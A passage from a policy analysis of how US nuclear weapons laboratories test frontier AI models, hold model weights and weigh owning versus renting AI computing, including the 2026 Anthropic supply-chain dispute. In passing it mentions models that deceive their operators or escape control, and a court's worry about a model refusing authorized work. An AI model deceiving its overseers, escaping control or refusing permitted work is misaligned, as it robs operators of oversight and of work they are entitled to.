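The background investigation for a Q clearance commonly takes months, but the June order lets the government examine a model for only 30 days. An agency therefore needs a standing team that is already cleared, because it could not hire and clear a specialist in time after a new model arrives. Few people know both weapons science and how to get the best performance out of an AI agent.

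The work with Anthropic suggests that one person does not need both weapons and AI expertise. NNSA's experts supplied the weapons knowledge, and the company's engineers built the classifier from a list they were allowed to see. Inside a laboratory, a weapons designer could write and grade the questions while an AI engineer ran the tests. The engineer would need a clearance, as would anyone from the company who came to help when the model behaved oddly. This requirement is a reason to start small, with existing staff, and would limit any program that tried to grow quickly.

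### Results that the public cannot check

If NNSA announced that a model was safe, outsiders would have to take its word. The June order has already drawn the same complaint. Federal agencies face a lawsuit over the testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favors the big companies that have read the framework, since the preview mostly left out open-source developers.

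The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers with secure facilities act as independent assessors. The weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centers, although the article's examples all have ties to the Defense Department. For tests of AI models on nuclear topics, one laboratory could write the questions and another could check the grading. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's warhead work.

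NNSA could also publish the number of tests, the general method and whether a model crossed a threshold, without releasing any of the questions. Anthropic published its classifier's scores in this way. Readers would still have to trust the test set to some extent, even if cleared reviewers checked it.

### Companies' reluctance to hand over weights

A company's model weights are its most valuable property, and each additional copy is another that could be stolen. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini advise developers to examine the scope and safeguards of pre-release access before engaging with the government. As long as testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse.

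The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would remove that choice, mainly by banning deployment. A fine of $7 million a week would be small compared with what Anthropic agreed to pay for computing at the Memphis sites.

The government may not need to compel companies to take part, because OpenAI's models already run on Venado at Los Alamos and Anthropic voluntarily put Claude into a top-secret environment. For ordinary tests, the company could keep control of the weights and run the model on a secure cloud that both it and the government trust. Only further training on secret data requires the government to keep a copy permanently. That would be the hardest request to agree on, and the government should probably make it only for models that have already done well on the nuclear questions.

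### Expertise in other risks

Weapons physicists have no special knowledge of most AI risks. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would cover risks outside their field, such as damage to civil liberties and the labor market, and models that deceive their operators or escape control. Los Alamos National Laboratory claims a wider role in *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a leaflet from its government affairs office. It offers to evaluate AI's safety and security and to help detect biological and cyber threats. The leaflet is a pitch for funding and contains no test results.

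DOE has some relevant expertise outside the weapons program. Under Biden's memorandum, it helped plan classified tests of AI models for biological weapons risks, with safeguards so that other countries would not mistake the tests for weapons development, according to the Center for Health Security (2024). But the NSA handled cyber threats, and the Department of Homeland Security led on chemical and biological ones, according to Lawfare.

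That division of labor still makes the most sense. The weapons laboratories should write, run and grade the nuclear tests, because hardly anyone else can. CAISI should keep the agreements with the companies and coordinate the other tests, since it has already done dozens of evaluations and most other risks do not involve Restricted Data. A single DOE program covering every risk would have to recruit much of the expertise other agencies already have, and its new staff would wait for the same clearances.

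## Whether the government should own AI capacity or rent it

Testing models on nuclear questions takes only a few racks of computers. But the laboratories also want AI for research and engineering, and companies own the best models. How much the government can rely on those models depends on its sovereign AI capacity, meaning the computing power, models and staff it can use for AI without a company's continuing consent.

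A government can control some parts of its AI capacity without controlling the others. If it owns the hardware, no company can switch the machines off, though they go out of date within a few years. If it has a copy of the model weights, it can keep running that model but still needs the developer for the next one. If it controls the data, no outsider can read what it puts into a model or gets out of it. Skilled staff run the machines and train the models, but they can leave for better-paid jobs.

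### Venado, the Amazon cloud and Solstice

In January 2025 Los Alamos agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on Venado. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that Microsoft would help install them. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. By August OpenAI's o3 model was running there for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to use on problems such as the aging of plutonium, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

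The government controls the machine, and a copy of o3's weights is almost certainly there too, because the model runs on a classified network. The license terms do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Los Alamos may retrain the model or keep running it after the contract ends. OpenAI may also have encrypted the weights so that laboratory staff can use the model but not copy it. OpenAI has released several models since o3, and Los Alamos needs OpenAI's agreement for every upgrade.

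On June 30, 2026, NNSA opened a cloud with Amazon Web Services, the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process Secret-level Restricted Data. The laboratories and weapons plants can use it to share engineering tools, run simulations and analyze data, according to NNSA (2026). The computers are probably Amazon's, since an Amazon vice president called them "our purpose-built government cloud infrastructure". NNSA decides who may see the data, but it would lose the service if Amazon withdrew. The announcement named no AI models, and control of the weights will depend on each model's license.

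Solstice is the largest of the three and the hardest to classify. DOE plans to build it at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle, using 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip is equivalent to 2 to 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would have the capacity of 200,000 to 250,000 H100s, about five times that of El Capitan and a fifth that of Colossus 2. One of its purposes is to train new frontier models for open science, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). The whole machine could finish a frontier training run in about six weeks on the lower of the two estimates for such a run, or in about a year on the higher.

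DOE has not disclosed who will pay for Solstice or how the partners will divide its time. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* mentions "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that the companies will pay part of the cost and use part of the machine. For *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*, Zhang (2025) asked the laboratories how the funding would be divided but got no details. DOE also gave no date for Solstice, though Oracle agreed to provide other AI computers immediately.

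| Government control of | Venado with OpenAI's models | Amazon cloud | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Full | Little | Partial, terms undisclosed |
| Model weights | Partial: a local copy, license unknown | Depends on each license | Potentially full for models DOE trains itself |
| Data | Full | Strong, though on Amazon's servers | Unclear where companies share the machine |
| Skilled staff | Strong for running the machine, weak for training models | Weak: Amazon runs the infrastructure | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle |

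### The case for ownership

Jason Pruet, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, compares AI to particle physics after the Second World War. Universities could not afford giant accelerators, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for them. He argued in an interview (Dickman 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*) that the government should now do the same for AI, because a typical university has 50 or 100 GPUs and Venado has about 2,500. He also said that "you can't have somebody else control your AI", any more than your oil or food. But he conceded that AI companies are so far ahead that partnership with them is "the only possible path".

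His plan also has a limit, because computers bought for secret work do little for universities. Several universities were using Venado when he gave the interview, but their researchers presumably lost access when Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network. The laboratory needs another machine for open research.

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) goes further than Pruet, arguing that the government should own and run data centers, train its own models, hire many more AI specialists and regulate AI companies somewhat like public utilities. It criticizes the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing time, for depending on companies to contribute the computers. Solstice would not be fully public by that standard either.

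One of Sitaraman and Pascal's arguments is that companies neglect work that few customers will pay for. This is clearly true of nuclear weapons, since a model of how plutonium ages has hardly any buyers and a company cannot gather the Restricted Data to train it. However, the government can pay for neglected work without owning the computers. They reply that defense contracts often run late and over budget, and that the government keeps hiring the same firms because it has few alternatives. That complaint is fair, but it also applies to government-owned supercomputers, which companies build under contract.

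They also expect public AI to be more accountable, since Congress, the courts and the press can examine what the government does. This argument is stronger for open research than for weapons work, where the press sees almost nothing. Private terms of service can also restrain the government. If the Pentagon owned a capable model, no supplier could refuse to let it use the model for mass surveillance, and the only limits would be the law and whatever oversight Congress exercised. Whether government ownership would improve accountability in such cases depends on how much one trusts those limits.

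Sitaraman and Pascal's most important argument for the laboratories is continuity. They considered it a real prospect that a government dependent on one or two suppliers could lose a critical service because of a dispute. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asked when a major technology company had ever cut off a service this way. He could not imagine a successful company withholding a critical product to spite one president, because the damage to its business would outlast the presidency.

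### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested the government's reliance on rented AI. Livermore had expanded access to Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000 in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. The Pentagon then demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries (Buntz, 2026, *Can your lab still use Claude?*).

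It is unclear whether Livermore's staff lost access to Claude, because no public account of the outcome has surfaced. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the laboratory among the users that the order could affect. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about its plans to phase Claude out.

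The effects are clearer at the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department. Parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The courts have since split. In August a California judge found the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label based on a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The weapons laboratories belong to DOE, but they also do projects for the Defense Department and probably cannot use Claude on those.

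Lockwood was right that a company would not want to lose the government's business. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude with two restrictions, but the government ended the relationship. Still, a scientist who relied on the model would lose access to it, just as if the company had withdrawn it.

Owning the hardware and holding the weights would have done little to protect the laboratories from Trump's order. The order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, so it would presumably have applied to a copy of Claude on Livermore's own computers. Having a second supplier was more useful, because the order did not affect the OpenAI models on Venado.

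Another interruption that summer makes a better case for holding weights. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Claude models, and Anthropic took them down for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A laboratory with the models' weights on a classified network could probably have kept using them, since its users there are cleared and nearly all are citizens. Few people depended on the models yet, because Anthropic had released them only days earlier. Losing a model that engineers had used for a year could stop a good deal of work.

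The appeals court's majority accepted a different worry, that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized. A company can change a model it hosts this way, but it cannot remotely change a copy on a classified network. That copy still keeps whatever tendencies it acquired in training. To remove them, the government would need a license that allows retraining and people who know how to do it.

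### The case for renting

At an Amazon conference in June 2026, NNSA Administrator Brandon Williams argued for renting AI capacity, according to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*. He called all government spending on AI "a rounding error" compared with industry's and said that a procurement cycle of five to seven years was too slow. He also said that agencies that build separate systems for security reasons end up in "the backwaters", while cloud services keep pace with industry.

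The spending comparison is about right for his own agency. ASC's entire budget for fiscal 2026 is about 6 percent of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay for computing at the Memphis sites. But this gap matters mostly for training frontier models, since the laboratories can afford enough computers to run trained models for their own staff.

Williams is right that five to seven years is too long, since AI chips can be two or three generations old by then. Government laboratories can move faster when they buy a standard design. For example, DOE announced Oak Ridge's Lux in October 2025, and it was running in 2026. Machines such as El Capitan take longer partly because the laboratories help develop new hardware for them, which would not be necessary for a few racks of ordinary AI chips.

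Renting can also cost much more. El Capitan cost $620 million. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $25 million a year, bringing the five-year total to about $750 million before staff and repairs. Renting 44,000 H100s continuously for five years at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $3.9 billion. At those prices, renting is cheaper only if the laboratory needs the machine less than about a fifth of the time. The real threshold would differ because a classified cloud probably costs more than an ordinary one and owners also pay for staff and buildings. Still, the gap is wide enough that the government should probably own computers for steady work, such as running models for staff every day, and rent for occasional peaks.

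The debate over NNSA's purchasing predates the current AI models. In April 2023, a National Academies committee warned that the agency's computing needs were diverging from what the market offered. It urged NNSA either to use the growing markets for cloud and AI hardware or to design suitable systems with vendors and other agencies. The committee was also concerned that a single company was assembling all of NNSA's exascale systems (Blatt, 2023, *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With 'Business as Usual'*).

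NNSA has since relied more on the AI market, by choosing Nvidia chips for Mission and Vision and opening the Amazon cloud. It has made less progress in reducing its dependence on one builder, because HPE is building both new machines. Amazon adds a second large supplier, though for different work.

The shortage of staff is a problem whether the government owns or rents AI capacity. The National Academies committee found that private companies attracted people from the laboratories with higher pay, more resources and more flexible work, while security rules made it hard for the laboratories to hire foreigners. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood, who worked in the AI infrastructure business when he wrote his reply, calls this absurd. He thinks the government would need to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best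 people.

Lockwood is more convincing about the people who train frontier models, because companies compete hard for them. The laboratories can much more easily hire people to run large computers, as they have for decades. Los Alamos staff work for Triad National Security, the contractor that manages the laboratory for NNSA, so even the most public of these arrangements relies on a private employer. Renting reduces the number of operators the government needs, but the government still needs experts who can judge whether a model works and whether a contract is good.

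### Security of model weights

A laboratory that hosts a model can protect it with guards, cleared staff and networks with no connection to the internet. These protections help most against remote hackers and are less effective against an insider, who could carry a large model out on a small drive.

For a commercial model, however, the laboratory's copy is an additional one that could be stolen. Suppose the chance of theft in a given year is 2 percent at the company and 0.5 percent at the laboratory. Although the laboratory is safer, its copy raises the chance that somebody steals the model from 2 to about 2.5 percent if the two risks are independent. A laboratory improves security only for weights that exist nowhere else, such as those of a model it has trained on Restricted Data.

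CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* adds that much of the work happens outside the closed networks, on less restricted systems where researchers prepare data, train models and collaborate with companies. Every new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in. Chinese state-linked hackers have already used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets. Hackers have more reason to attack a laboratory's partners if the laboratory itself is hard to break into.

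CSIS, a Washington think tank, also warns that if hackers broke into a laboratory's computers to steal a commercial model, the government might mistake the attack for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly. That risk might deter some attackers, but it would make a successful attack more dangerous.

Connecting the laboratories and plants through the Amazon cloud makes it easier to share work, but it could also let an intruder or a disloyal employee reach more of it. NNSA says the cloud keeps boundaries between users, and its safety will depend on how well those boundaries work. Nobody has published a comparison of how well companies and laboratories protect model weights, so the general claim that laboratories are safer remains unproven.

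### What the Genesis Mission has funded

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It will link all 17 DOE laboratories with companies and universities. NNSA's first projects under the plan will run on Amazon's cloud. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Horwath puts the whole plan at $5 billion, but it is unclear how much of that Congress has provided.

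A week after the order, NNSA published a request for information on AI for national security. NNSA asked model developers, cloud companies, universities and others about building and running AI on classified systems, preparing training data, improving models, and possible forms of partnership. The aims include faster development of nuclear weapons and "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering, according to NNSA (2025). Replies were due by January 23, 2026. The request awarded no money and did not commit NNSA to buy anything.

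The most certain funding comes from the tax and spending law of July 2025. Besides the $115 million for AI in nuclear security, it gave DOE $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, according to CSIS. The $70 million for secure AI computing at Pacific Northwest is still a request. Together, the three sums are less than the $455 million that President Biden requested for an earlier DOE program, which Sitaraman and Pascal feared might be too small.

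Sums of this size could pay for computers to run models and for training on the laboratories' own data, but building a government rival to the frontier companies would cost far more. NNSA could gain some independence more cheaply by asking for contracts that let it keep running an installed model after the contract ends and retrain it on secret data. Companies would probably charge for both rights, and they might resist retraining because it would give laboratory staff closer access to the weights.
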